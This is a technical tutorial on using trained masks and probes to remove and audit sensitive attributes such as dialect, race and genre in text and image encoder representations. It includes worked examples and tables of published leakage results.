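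A gate of 0.5 on a final unit, as in the middle row of the table, does not hide the unit's information, because it only halves the value and a recipient can double it again. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* that only a true zero is guaranteed to block a unit completely. After training they round each gate to 0 or 1, and during training they limit how often gates take values in between, so that rounding changes little. They also compared these gates with REINFORCE, an unbiased method that tries out random masks and reinforces those that work. REINFORCE took at least seven times as long and selected more units.

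Csordás and colleagues combined random gates with the straight-through estimator. Their method, Gumbel-sigmoid sampling, draws s in an equivalent way but skips the stretching and rounds the result, so the network always runs with a mask of zeros and ones. The gradient passes through the unrounded s. They write l for log α, and each entry is on with probability σ(l). They set every l so that this probability started at 90%, and they drew four to eight masks for each batch of examples to reduce the noise in the gradients. A penalty proportional to the sum of all l lowers the probabilities during training. At the end, entries with a probability above 50% stay on. They used binary masks because a mask with intermediate values could rescale weights and make the network compute something new.

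Training a mask does not require randomness. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that isolate attributes in language models, includes masks of the form σ(m/T) with no noise. Lowering the temperature T during training pushes the values towards 0 and 1, and a penalty on the size of m encourages small masks.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) uses hard concrete gates on the final vector of a frozen text encoder to learn a single mask, which marks the units that reveal a sensitive concept, such as a person's medical condition. A classifier that receives only the units the mask keeps has to tell sentences that mention the concept from the same sentences with those words deleted. The mask therefore finds units that are sufficient to detect the concept. If other units carry the same information, the sparsity penalty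 favors leaving them out of the mask, so switching off only the marked units may leave the concept detectable.

### Zero loss with everything revealed

All these techniques search for masks with a low loss. A low loss does not guarantee that the toxicity vector hides dialect, as a small example shows.

Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and suppose an encoder has four units with the values 5a, b, a and 5b. The mask for a is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the mask for b is (0, 0, 1, 1). In one triplet, x0 has a = 1 and b = 1, x1 has a = 1 and b = 0, and x2 has a = 0 and b = 1.

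| Text | All four units | Kept for a | Kept for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | (5, 1, 1, 5) | (5, 1) | (1, 5) |
| x1 | (5, 0, 1, 0) | (5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x2 | (0, 1, 0, 5) | (0, 1) | (0, 5) |

With the mask for a, x0 is at distance 1 from x1 and 5 from x2, so the triplet loss is max(1 − 5 + 2, 0) = max(−2, 0) = 0. By symmetry, the loss for b is also 0, and any other starting values of a and b give the same distances. The masks share no units, so the overlap term is 0. The classifier losses can get arbitrarily close to zero, because one unit in each half encodes the right attribute perfectly.

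Yet both attributes can be predicted exactly from each half. The second unit of the vector for a equals b, so a probe on that vector predicts b with 100% accuracy. None of the three definitions of removal holds. Even the group averages differ, since the second unit averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other.

The masks (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) would remove the unwanted attribute completely if a and b were independent. Their loss is also zero, so the method does not favor them over other masks with zero loss. It rewards relative distance and disjoint units, neither of which is necessary or sufficient for independence.

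A sparsity penalty would help in this case, because the better masks keep fewer units. But suppose the encoder has only two units, with the values 5a + b and a + 5b, and each mask keeps one of them. The distances are again 1 and 5, so both triplet losses are zero, and neither mask can be smaller without becoming empty. The first unit takes the values 0, 1, 5 and 6 for the four combinations of a and b, so it identifies both attributes. No mask on these units can separate a from b, although a weighted combination could.

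A larger margin would help in the four-unit example. With a margin of 5, the leaking mask for a has a loss of 1 and the clean one has a loss of 0. But the right margin can't be known in advance, because it depends on the scale of the encoder's vectors and on how strongly each attribute shows up in them. Zhang and colleagues used a margin of 2 throughout their main experiments. In a separate test on film reviews, leakage fell somewhat as they increased the margin.

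Even when the margin is never satisfied, the loss depends little on whether the mask includes a unit with small values. Suppose ordinary differences between two tweets put x0 and x1 at distance 3, and one more unit holds 0.1 × b. Including that unit raises the distance to √9.01, or about 3.0017, so the loss barely changes. A probe can still recover b perfectly by multiplying the unit by 10.

Disjoint masks on weights guarantee even less separation than disjoint masks on units, because a hidden unit that encodes dialect can affect both vectors through different weights. Both vectors also depend on the same blocks below the masked ones.

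The example is artificial, but real encoders also have units that carry information about several attributes, and they may store the same information in more than one place. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) trained separate classifiers for age, gender and race on CLIP's 512-unit vectors for photographs of faces. It took the 100 most important units for each attribute and found that the same units often carried information about more than one. De Cao and colleagues found a possible case of duplication in a language model. They could reverse its choice between a singular and a plural verb in 88.8% of cases by overwriting five of its 1,300 units at the subject noun. They suspect that the model goes on to store the subject's number in other units, and that the five only start the process.

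*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines a stricter requirement called consistency. Applied to an encoder, it means that two inputs with the same value of a must have the same representation of a, however much they differ otherwise. The distance between zᵃ(x0) and zᵃ(x1) would have to be 0, whereas the triplet loss accepts any distance that is at least 2 less than the distance to x2. A toxicity vector that met this requirement would be identical for all toxic tweets, so it would reveal nothing about dialect beyond what the toxicity label reveals. But it also couldn't carry any information except the label. Independence given the label is less restrictive, because it lets vectors vary within a class.

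Classification losses can favour leakage when the attributes are correlated. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, analyse a simple case with noisy measurements of two attributes whose correlation is 0.8. The linear predictor of the first attribute with the lowest squared error gives a weight of 0.81 to the measurement of that attribute and 0.14 to the measurement of the other, because the second measurement helps to compensate for noise in the first. Such predictions explain 91.9% of the variance with the correlation and 87.6% without it. Similarly, a toxicity classifier trained on the lopsided tweets gains from a vector that includes some dialect information. Funke and colleagues conclude that the objective must explicitly require independence, and that this should be independence conditional on the attributes when they are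 correlated.

### Practical choices and warning signs

The method requires labels for both attributes, so every training tweet needs a dialect or race label even if the only aim is a toxicity vector. Organisations that want to hide a sensitive attribute may not be allowed to collect it. Labelling only one attribute is not enough in general. Shu and colleagues show that labels for style alone do not guarantee a separation of style from content. Labelling errors matter most in the rare combinations, because nearly all triplets depend on them. Mislabelling a few of the 150 tweets in the earlier example would affect many triplets.

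A mask learns whatever distinguishes x1 from x2, which may include more than the intended attribute. In the experiment on meaning and syntax, x2 keeps the function words of x0 and nearly always its length, while a translation into Czech and back can change both. A "syntax" mask could therefore succeed by tracking sentence length or particular function words. Zhang and colleagues tested syntax partly by predicting the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, but depth tends to grow with length, so this test can't show whether the mask learned syntax or length. The sentence pairs of Tsai and colleagues have a similar weakness, since deleting the sensitive words also makes a sentence shorter and often ungrammatical. With triplets built from labels, random differences in topic or length average out, but differences that correlate with the label do not. If the two groups of writers tend to write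 about different subjects, the dialect mask will also pick up subject matter.

If two masks each keep 95% of the weights, they must share at least 90% of the weights, regardless of the overlap term. Disjoint masks can keep at most 100% of the weights between them, for example half each. But Zhao and colleagues' masks worked best when they initially kept most of the weights. Anyone who describes two masks as separate parts of an encoder should therefore report how much they overlap. Csordás and colleagues measure this by dividing the number of weights that both masks keep by the number that at least one keeps, so 0 means fully separate and 1 means identical. Two masks that each keep 95% of the weights would score at least 0.90.

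A mask can also stay open because its scores barely moved. Zhao and colleagues draw the initial scores from a uniform distribution and shift it to control how many start below the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, scores between 0.49 and 0.69 would start with 5% of the weights off. Their experiments on this starting share used a learning rate of 0.00005. Their optimiser, Adam, moves a score by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so 1,000 steps could shift it by about 0.05. In the example, 70% of the weights would start too far above the threshold to switch off in that time. Counting the entries that have changed since the start reveals this problem. The net share of open weights is less informative, because entries that close can offset others that open. When Zhang and colleagues started from a BERT model that they had already pruned, mask training changed the share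 of weights switched off by only about 1%, but that figure doesn't show how many individual entries changed.

The weight on the overlap term, λ₂, is hard to set because the term is a raw count. If two weight masks each start with a random 5% switched off, both leave on about 6.4 million of the same weights in every BERT block, while the triplet losses start near 2. With the overlap counted per block, λ₂ has to be well below one in a million, or the overlap term will dominate and switch off weights regardless of what they encode. If λ₂ is much smaller still, the term has no effect. Training once with λ₂ set to zero is a useful check. If the resulting masks overlap just as much, the penalty had no effect.

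## Testing whether a new classifier recovers the attribute

A mask can reach a low training loss and still leave dialect easy to read from the toxicity vector, so the loss does not measure leakage. The standard test trains a probe after everything else is finished. For a toxicity mask, it has six steps:

1. Finish training the mask, fix every setting, and compute the masked vectors.
2. Gather new tweets in which dialect and toxicity are uncorrelated, and divide them by author into a training part and a test part.
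3. Train a new probe on the training part to predict dialect from the masked vectors.
4. Score the probe on the test part by balanced accuracy or AUROC.
5. Compare the score with chance, and with the score of the same kind of probe on the unmasked vectors.
6. Repeat with other random seeds and other types of probe.

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each dialect group, averaged over the groups. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a random tweet in one dialect a higher score than a random tweet in the other, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures however unequal the groups are, whereas the chance level for plain accuracy depends on the group sizes. In the biographies on which Simai and colleagues tested gender removal, 53.7% were of men, so a probe accuracy of about 56% was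 only two points better than always answering "male". In one of their sets of tweets, always naming the more common dialect would be 63% accurate.

A probe that guesses at random also rarely scores exactly 50%. On 1,000 balanced test tweets, 95% of such probes would score between about 47% and 53%. On 10,000 tweets, the range narrows to about 49% to 51%.

### Why the classifier has to be new

Elazar and Goldberg trained a new classifier and found that the attribute had not been completely removed, although their adversary's results suggested it had. Their encoder was an LSTM that produced one vector per tweet. The sentiment classifier and the adversary, two small networks with one hidden layer each, both received this vector. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary left the vector unchanged but flipped the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. Each update therefore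 improved the adversary and changed the encoder to make the adversary's task harder.

They trained on 166,000 tweets and tested on 10,000, with both labels balanced, so the new classifier's accuracy of 56.0% is far too high to be luck. They repeated the experiment with gender and age, and with a second target task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Its first column of figures comes from networks they trained to predict the sensitive attribute directly from the text.

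| Target task and sensitive attribute | Direct prediction | New classifier, no adversary | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

In every row of the table, the adversary itself finished at about 50%. The test also needs the untreated encoder for comparison. On the mention task, adversarial training removed only 2.1 of the 9.4 points above chance for age, compared with 8.4 of 21.5 for race. Age still ended with the lower score, 57.3% against 63.1%, because it was harder to predict to begin with. For a mask inside the encoder, the unmasked score is a reference point, but the masked score can exceed it.

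Strengthening the adversary helped only somewhat. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, increased its weight in the loss, and trained several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced race leakage on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could no longer learn the task. No setting worked best for all the attributes, and none stopped the leakage.

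Overfitting does not explain the gap. If the encoder had hidden the attribute only in the adversary's training tweets, a new classifier trained and tested on those tweets would have scored at chance, but it scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. Rare words seem to explain part of the gap. The tweets whose race label new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than the others, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the encoder's vectors for these words had received too few updates to lose their association with one group.

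Any classifier or penalty used to learn a mask influences which information the mask hides, so its final score is not independent evidence that the attribute has been removed.

### New authors and new kinds of text

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) questioned how far these findings extend. It re-examined gender and age, but not race, using data from 436 Twitter users with up to 1,000 tweets each. With so few people, a probe can do well by learning the habits and topics of individual writers, so a test should divide its data by author.

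They set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. After adversarial training, the probe predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5%, still reliably above chance. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. Accuracy was reliably different from chance in only two cases, gender in one set of tweets (50.7%) and age in blogs (55.1%). Accuracy for gender on tweets by 100 other authors was 52.6%, which was not reliably different from chance. Transfer was just as poor without adversarial training, with accuracy for age dropping from 67.9% on the original collection to between 50% and 51% on the others.

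Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned accidental correlations in one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new data. This argument is good for bias but weaker for privacy. They trained all their probes on the original tweets, so the failure on blogs shows only that one prediction rule did not transfer. A recipient who knows the ages of some bloggers could still train a new probe on the blog vectors. An auditor should therefore train probes on the kind of text that recipients will have, and use transfer tests to check whether a leak depends on one dataset.

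### Correlated labels

If dialect and toxicity are correlated in the probe's data, the probe can predict dialect by detecting toxicity, which the vector is supposed to encode. Elazar and Goldberg also trained encoders on data in which one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. A probe tested on such data could predict race with 80% accuracy from sentiment alone, so they trained and tested their probes on balanced data, where sentiment does not predict race. Race leakage was still 73.5%, nine points higher than for the encoder trained on balanced tweets, which shows that the skewed data had made the encoder itself leak more.

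Balancing only the test data is not enough. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for a sensitive attribute can rely on features of the target even when the attribute's own features are perfectly predictive. The proof covers max-margin classifiers, which choose the dividing line farthest from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same line if it trains for long enough on separable data.

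Suppose, for example, that one unit encodes dialect and another encodes toxicity, and the probe's training set contains (1, 1) and (3, −1) from one dialect and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) from the other. The sign of the dialect unit separates the groups with a margin of 1. The sum of both units is 2 for the first group and −2 for the second, which gives a wider margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41, so the probe uses the sum. A new tweet from the first dialect with the values (0.8, −1) has a sum of −0.2, so the probe misclassifies it, although the dialect unit alone would have classified it correctly. Correlated training data can therefore make leakage look smaller as well as larger.

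The simplest remedy is to sample equally from the four combinations of dialect and toxicity. This discards much of the data when they are skewed. If the two rare combinations each make up 7.5% of the tweets, 1,000 tweets yield a balanced set of only 300.

On balanced data, it also helps to give the probe the toxicity label as an extra input. Some vectors, like the one in the coin-flip example, reveal dialect only in combination with the label, and a probe without the label would miss that leak. Because the data is balanced, the label alone doesn't help predict dialect, so any success still depends on the vector.

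### Probes that are too weak

Let two units u₁ and u₂ each be −1 or +1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let the sensitive attribute be their product:

| u₁ | u₂ | A = u₁ × u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

Neither unit alone carries any information about A. A linear probe computes a score a × u₁ + b × u₂, which is a + b or −(a + b) when A is 1, and a − b or −(a − b) when A is −1. Because both pairs are symmetric around zero, a score from one group is above a score from the other as often as it is below, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any a and b. Logistic regression fitted to these data learns a constant output, although the linear rule "A is 1 if u₁ + u₂ is above 1" would be right for three of the four rows. A nonlinear probe can classify every row correctly by computing |u₁ + u₂|, which is 2 when A is 1 and 0 when A is −1.

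In this example, a mask that keeps only one of the two units removes A completely, while a mask that keeps both leaves it fully recoverable. A fitted linear probe scores the same in both cases.

Using one nonlinear probe is not enough either. After the method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) was applied to remove gender from representations, classifiers with one particular kernel could no longer detect it, but other nonlinear classifiers still could. A kernel is a similarity formula that lets a linear method draw curved boundaries.

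Simai and colleagues use probes with five hidden layers of 128 units, train each one three times from different starting points, and count the highest accuracy as the leakage. They point out that much earlier work used a single hidden layer of 100 units, which can make removal look better than it is.

One of Simai and colleagues' own results suggests how much a probe can miss. To make a language model's output less toxic, they altered its internal vectors with MiMiC, an existing method that adjusts the vectors' averages and covariances. New probes could then tell toxic prompts from harmless ones 71.3% of the time. When they applied the inverse of the MiMiC formula to the altered vectors before training new probes, the probes reached 84.9%. A fixed calculation on the vectors cannot add information, so the earlier probes had missed some.

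Trying many probes can overstate how well the attribute is recovered, because the best of several scores tends to be higher than a typical one even if every probe performs at chance. On 1,000 balanced tweets, the best of ten independent chance-level probes would score about 52.4% on average. An auditor can choose the probe on separate validation data, or repeat the whole procedure with shuffled dialect labels to estimate the best score expected by chance.

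### Faces after linear removal

The largest comparison of linear and nonlinear probes comes from He and colleagues. They used CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses", and formed 85 pairs, each with one attribute as the target and another as the sensitive attribute. Four frozen vision encoders, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, turned 161,840 images of 8,142 people into vectors of 768 units. He and colleagues then applied LEACE, which makes the average vectors of the two sensitive groups coincide. They fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained the probes on another and tested them on a third. The nonlinear probe was a neural network with two hidden layers. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four encoders:

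| Probe for the sensitive attribute after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Nonlinear, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

LEACE guarantees the 0.5 for linear probes on the data it was fitted to, and this protection against linear probes largely held for new people. The nonlinear probe still recovered most attributes easily. Anyone who tested these vectors only with linear probes would have concluded that very little information was left.

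CelebA attributes are visible facial features, and most aren't sensitive, so the exact figures may not apply to attributes such as dialect or illness. But a mask trained with triplets isn't guaranteed to stop even a linear classifier from recovering the attribute, so it should also be tested with a nonlinear one.

### What the label already reveals

He and colleagues calculate how well the target label alone predicts the sensitive attribute. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of positive target labels in the two sensitive groups, so that β = π₁ − π₀. Using the label itself as the score gives

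AUROC = π₁(1 − π₀) + ½[π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀)] = ½ + β/2.

The first term covers pairs in which only the member of the first group has a positive label, and the bracket covers ties. If β is negative, reversing the score gives ½ + |β|/2, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling. In the skewed set of tweets where β is 0.7, the ceiling is 0.85.

If a vector contains no information about the sensitive attribute beyond what the label provides, no probe's true AUROC can exceed this ceiling. A score reliably above it therefore shows conditional leakage. A lower score doesn't rule leakage out, because the probe may have picked up other information about the attribute while failing to use its association with the label.

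To measure conditional leakage, He and colleagues compared only people with the same target label. They gave the probe the label along with the vector, computed the AUROC within each label class, and averaged the results, weighted by the number of pairs in each class. After LEACE, this conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900 on CelebA, and between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained. To find the level that chance could produce, they shuffled the sensitive attribute within each label class and retrained the probes, which gave a threshold of 0.523.

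### How removing an overall difference creates another

When β is not zero and the vectors keep a linear signal of the target, equalising the overall averages leaves differences within the label classes. In the tweets with a β of 0.7, call the group with 85% toxic labels group 1 and the one with 15% group 0. Suppose a score places toxic tweets one point above non-toxic ones in each group. To equalise the groups' averages, group 1 has to move down by 0.7:

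| | Non-toxic | Toxic | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Group 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The averages now match, but toxic tweets from group 1 score 0.3 and those from group 0 score 1, so the adjustment has created conditional leakage. It has also made the score less useful, because a toxic tweet from group 1 is now only 0.3 points above a non-toxic tweet from group 0, and ordinary variation between tweets will often reverse their order. Such pairs are common in this set because most toxic tweets come from group 1 and most non-toxic ones from group 0. On CelebA, He and colleagues predicted this loss of usefulness from the untreated vectors and explained 92% to 96% of its variation across the attribute pairs.

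Conditional leakage can survive even if β is zero. For a binary attribute, LEACE removes at most one direction. Dialect may appear along different directions in toxic and non-toxic tweets, in which case LEACE cannot remove both.

### Chest tubes in X-rays

He and colleagues tested a more realistic release with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The target was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. This gives a β of 0.77 and an imputation ceiling of 0.886. The table shows AUROCs for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. Its last column is for task-conditional LEACE, the remedy He and colleagues propose.

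| Prediction | Untreated | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a classifier could still recover the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. Its AUROC was 0.771, and chance could explain at most 0.578. The vectors would nevertheless have passed two common checks for release, because a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and the best probe on new patients scored 0.804, below the ceiling. LEACE also made the vectors much worse for linear diagnosis. Pneumothorax was hardest to detect in patients who already had a tube, as we would expect from the example with the two groups of tweets.

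Task-conditional LEACE makes the average vectors with and without a tube equal within each diagnosis, but leaves the overall difference that the diagnosis implies. The hospital needs both labels to fit the method, but can then apply one fixed formula to every vector without knowing the patient's diagnosis. The method recovered about three quarters of the linear accuracy lost to LEACE, while conditional leakage stayed about the same. Its vector-alone score of 0.857 includes more of what the diagnosis implies, so an auditor who looked only at vector-alone scores would wrongly rank it as the leakier method.

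Neither method protected against nonlinear probes. The medical evidence comes from one pair of attributes, and each test portion had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. On CelebA, the remedy helped mainly when the attributes were strongly associated, and its advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

He and colleagues also tried an existing method that subtracts the overall difference between the groups from the vectors. It increased the nonlinear probe's conditional AUROC for RAD-DINO from 0.877 to 0.944. Part of that overall difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting it moves the vectors of patients with a tube away from those of other patients with the same diagnosis. A method designed to hide an attribute can therefore make it easier to recover, and detecting this requires a conditional test.

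### Requirements for a claim about masks

A test of masks should use exactly what the recipient will get. If training used gates with values between 0 and 1, the auditor should round them before computing the vectors. If recipients also get toxicity labels or a second masked vector, the probe should get them too, because a probe may be able to recover dialect from two vectors together even when it can't from either one alone, as with the two units in the product example.

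Masks trained from different starting points can differ greatly, so one successful mask is weak evidence that the method works reliably. A data holder may reasonably train ten masks and release the best, but has to choose it on validation data and then test it on data not used in the choice. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs, selected by the difference between target accuracy and leakage, so their results are likely to be better than those of a typical run.

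The comparison should include the unmasked encoder and random masks that keep the same number of weights or units. If random masks reduce dialect leakage as much as the trained mask does, training has not found the parts that carry dialect, and the reduction comes from damaging the encoder in general. The comparison should also include toxicity accuracy on the same vectors to help detect this general damage.

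The auditor should run a linear probe and several nonlinear ones on balanced data from new authors, giving each probe the toxicity label as an extra input. Results should be reported separately for each toxicity class, since an average can hide a leak in the smaller class. If the data is released in its natural proportions, conditional AUROC and the imputation ceiling show how much of the remaining risk comes from the vectors and how much from the label.

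A claim of removal needs a tolerance for leakage, fixed in advance, and enough test data to show that leakage is below it. A probe accuracy of 50.4% on 1,000 balanced tweets is compatible with a true accuracy as high as 53.5%. With the same accuracy on 10,000 tweets, the upper limit is about 51.4%. The second result would support the claim that these probes, with this amount of training data, gain less than 1.5 points over chance. If a stronger attacker is plausible, He et al. recommend nonlinear removal within each label class, or protection outside the vectors, such as restricted access and data-use agreements.

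## How much masked BERT leaked

Most of what is known about leakage from trained masks comes from three experiments by Zhang and colleagues. In two, on film reviews and tweets, they trained a probe to recover the unwanted attribute. The third, on syntax and meaning, tested separation in other ways. Masked encoders usually leaked less than the unmasked encoder and other methods, but leakage never fell to chance. Masks on hidden units leaked more than masks on weights every time.

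### Data, probe and comparison methods

The reviews come from the film website IMDB. Zhang and colleagues kept two genres, dramas, whose reviews tend to be positive, and horror films, whose reviews tend to be negative. From the reviews, and likewise from the tweets, they drew a skewed training set and a balanced test set. The table gives the share of each combination in per cent:

| Reviews | Tweets | Original reviews | Original tweets | Training | Test |
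|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, drama | Toxic, Black author | 41.2 | 15.4 | 42.5 | 25 |
| Negative, horror | Non-toxic, white author | 31.4 | 46.9 | 42.5 | 25 |
| Negative, drama | Non-toxic, Black author | 20.0 | 20.8 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Positive, horror | Toxic, white author | 7.4 | 16.9 | 7.5 | 25 |

The training sets are more skewed than the original data, especially for tweets. In the original reviews, 67% of dramas and 19% of horror films got a positive verdict, a difference of 48 percentage points. In the original tweets, the difference in toxicity between the two groups of authors was 16 points. The difference is 70 points in both training sets.

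After training each model on the skewed set, they froze it and trained a probe on balanced data to predict the other attribute. The probe was a small feedforward network, which they call a single-layer MLP. With balanced data, chance accuracy is 50%.

They compared the two kinds of mask with five other methods. "Untuned" is the original BERT with a new classification layer on top. "Fine-tuned" is BERT with all its weights trained on the target task in the usual way. "Adversarial" adds a classifier for the unwanted attribute and a gradient-reversal layer, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. DRLST adds an adversary to a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a text into a vector and reconstruct the text from it. DRLST-BERT is the same model with BERT as its encoder.

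### Film reviews

The next table shows accuracy on the target attribute and leakage of the other, both in per cent. The target is sentiment in the first pair of columns and genre in the second.

| Method | Sentiment | Genre leakage | Genre | Sentiment leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 82.3 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5 | 85.5 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| Adversarial | 86.8 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 75.5 |
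| Weight masks | 88.0 | 72.0 | 87.0 | 73.0 |
| Unit masks | 88.0 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| DRLST | 62.1 | 59.0 | 65.6 | 61.1 |
| DRLST-BERT | 67.5 | 66.3 | 71.4 | 70.3 |

Weight masks predicted sentiment slightly better than fine-tuned BERT and genre about equally well, without changing any of BERT's weights. They also leaked less than the fine-tuned model, by 13.5 points for genre and 13 for sentiment. But a probe on the sentiment vector could still tell a drama from a horror film 72% of the time.

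The case for unit masks is much weaker. Their genre leakage was only 1.3 points below that of adversarial training, and their sentiment leakage was 3.5 points above it. Zhang and colleagues describe both kinds of mask as encoding less sentiment information than the other methods, but for unit masks this holds only against untuned and fine-tuned BERT.

DRLST leaked the least because its vectors held little information of any kind. It predicted sentiment with 62.1% accuracy, 20 points below a simple classifier on untuned BERT. Ranking the methods in the table by leakage alone would put DRLST first despite this low accuracy.

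Zhang and colleagues also plotted the vectors in two dimensions. In the sentiment vectors of the fine-tuned and adversarial models, negative reviews of dramas and of horror films formed separate groups. With the masks, the two genres overlapped more, though not completely, which fits the leakage scores.

### Toxicity and race

On the tweets, the differences between methods were larger:

| Method | Toxicity | Race leakage |
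|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 70.4 | 93.0 |
| Adversarial | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Weight masks | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| Unit masks | 71.4 | 63.5 |
| DRLST | 66.4 | 86.6 |
| DRLST-BERT | 68.0 | 90.0 |

Fine-tuning BERT to detect toxicity raised race leakage from 76.8% to 93.0%, although the loss had no term for race. The link between race and toxicity in the skewed training set may not fully explain this increase. Hauzenberger and colleagues balanced the dialect groups within each toxicity class of their training data, and their fine-tuned BERT also leaked 93.0%.

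Both kinds of mask leaked less than every other method here. With untuned BERT, race was easier to predict from the vector than toxicity was. Weight masks reversed this, with 59.8% for race and 70.4% for toxicity. This is the best evidence that masking can shift a representation towards the target attribute.

The target scores are less informative for tweets than for reviews. All seven methods detected toxicity with 66% to 72% accuracy, so a method could lose most of what BERT encodes about a tweet and still score close to the others.

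A probe that is right 59.8% of the time is nearly harmless for a single tweet, but a recipient who holds many vectors from the same person can combine the guesses. If the person always writes in the same dialect and the probe's errors are independent from tweet to tweet, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time over 25 tweets and about 98% over 101. Real errors are not independent, since people repeat themselves, so the true figures would be lower. Combining guesses would still improve accuracy, so a privacy guarantee for individual tweets does not protect the person who wrote them.

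### What share the masks removed

To compare the attributes fairly, it helps to calculate how much of the untuned encoder's above-chance accuracy disappeared:

share removed = (untuned leakage − leakage after treatment) / (untuned leakage − 50)

For race and weight masks, this gives (76.8 − 59.8) / (76.8 − 50) = 17.0 / 26.8, or 63%. The other shares are calculated the same way, and a negative share means leakage went up.

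| Method | Genre | Sentiment | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight masks | 30% | 29% | 63% |
| Unit masks | 8% | 10% | 50% |
| Adversarial | 4% | 21% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned | −13% | −11% | −60% |

On reviews, more than two thirds of the recoverable signal remained with the better kind of mask, and about nine tenths remained with the other. On tweets, weight masks removed most of the signal.

Adversarial training looks somewhat better if its effect is measured from the fine-tuned model, which it modifies. It cut race leakage from 93.0% to 67.0%, removing 60% of that model's above-chance accuracy. Weight masks still removed more by the same measure, 77%.

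These percentages describe what one probe could do, and they depend on the scale used. On balanced data, a guess that is right 76.8% of the time carries at least 0.22 bits of information about the label, and one that is right 59.8% of the time carries at least 0.03 bits. Measured by these minimums, the reduction for race would be 87% instead of 63%. Neither percentage measures the total information in the vectors.

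### Errors in each group

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the toxicity classifiers treated the two groups of authors equally. The true positive rate is the share of toxic tweets that a classifier marks as toxic, and the true negative rate is the share of non-toxic tweets that it marks as non-toxic. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if both rates are the same in both groups. The gaps between the groups were smaller with masks than with the other methods, which tended to mark too many tweets by Black authors as toxic. Zhang and colleagues show these gaps only in a chart, without the numbers.

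If a vector is independent of race given the toxicity label, every classifier that uses it will satisfy equalised odds. But a classifier can also satisfy equalised odds by ignoring race information in its input, so the small gaps are compatible with the leakage of 59.8%.

Equalised odds also assumes that the toxicity labels are correct. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) introduced this collection of tweets. Of its annotators, 48% came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States, so many may have had little experience of African American English. Only 56% of the tweets had a label that at least four of their five annotators agreed on. A classifier that matches these labels equally well for both groups can still repeat the annotators' mistakes about one group.

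Zhang and colleagues measured sentiment accuracy on film reviews for each of the four combinations of sentiment and genre, then repeated the test with weaker correlations in the training set. A model that relies on genre will do badly on positive reviews of horror films or negative reviews of dramas, so its worst score will be far below its average. In each cell of the table, the first number is the average accuracy and the second is the accuracy for the worst group.

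| Share of the rarer sentiment within a genre | Fine-tuned | Adversarial | Weight masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (strong correlation) | 84.3 / 69.3 | 84.5 / 72.0 | 87.8 / 77.0 |
| 25% (moderate) | 86.8 / 72.0 | 86.5 / 76.8 | 86.3 / 80.5 |
| 50% (none) | 88.5 / 86.0 | 88.0 / 87.0 | 86.8 / 85.3 |

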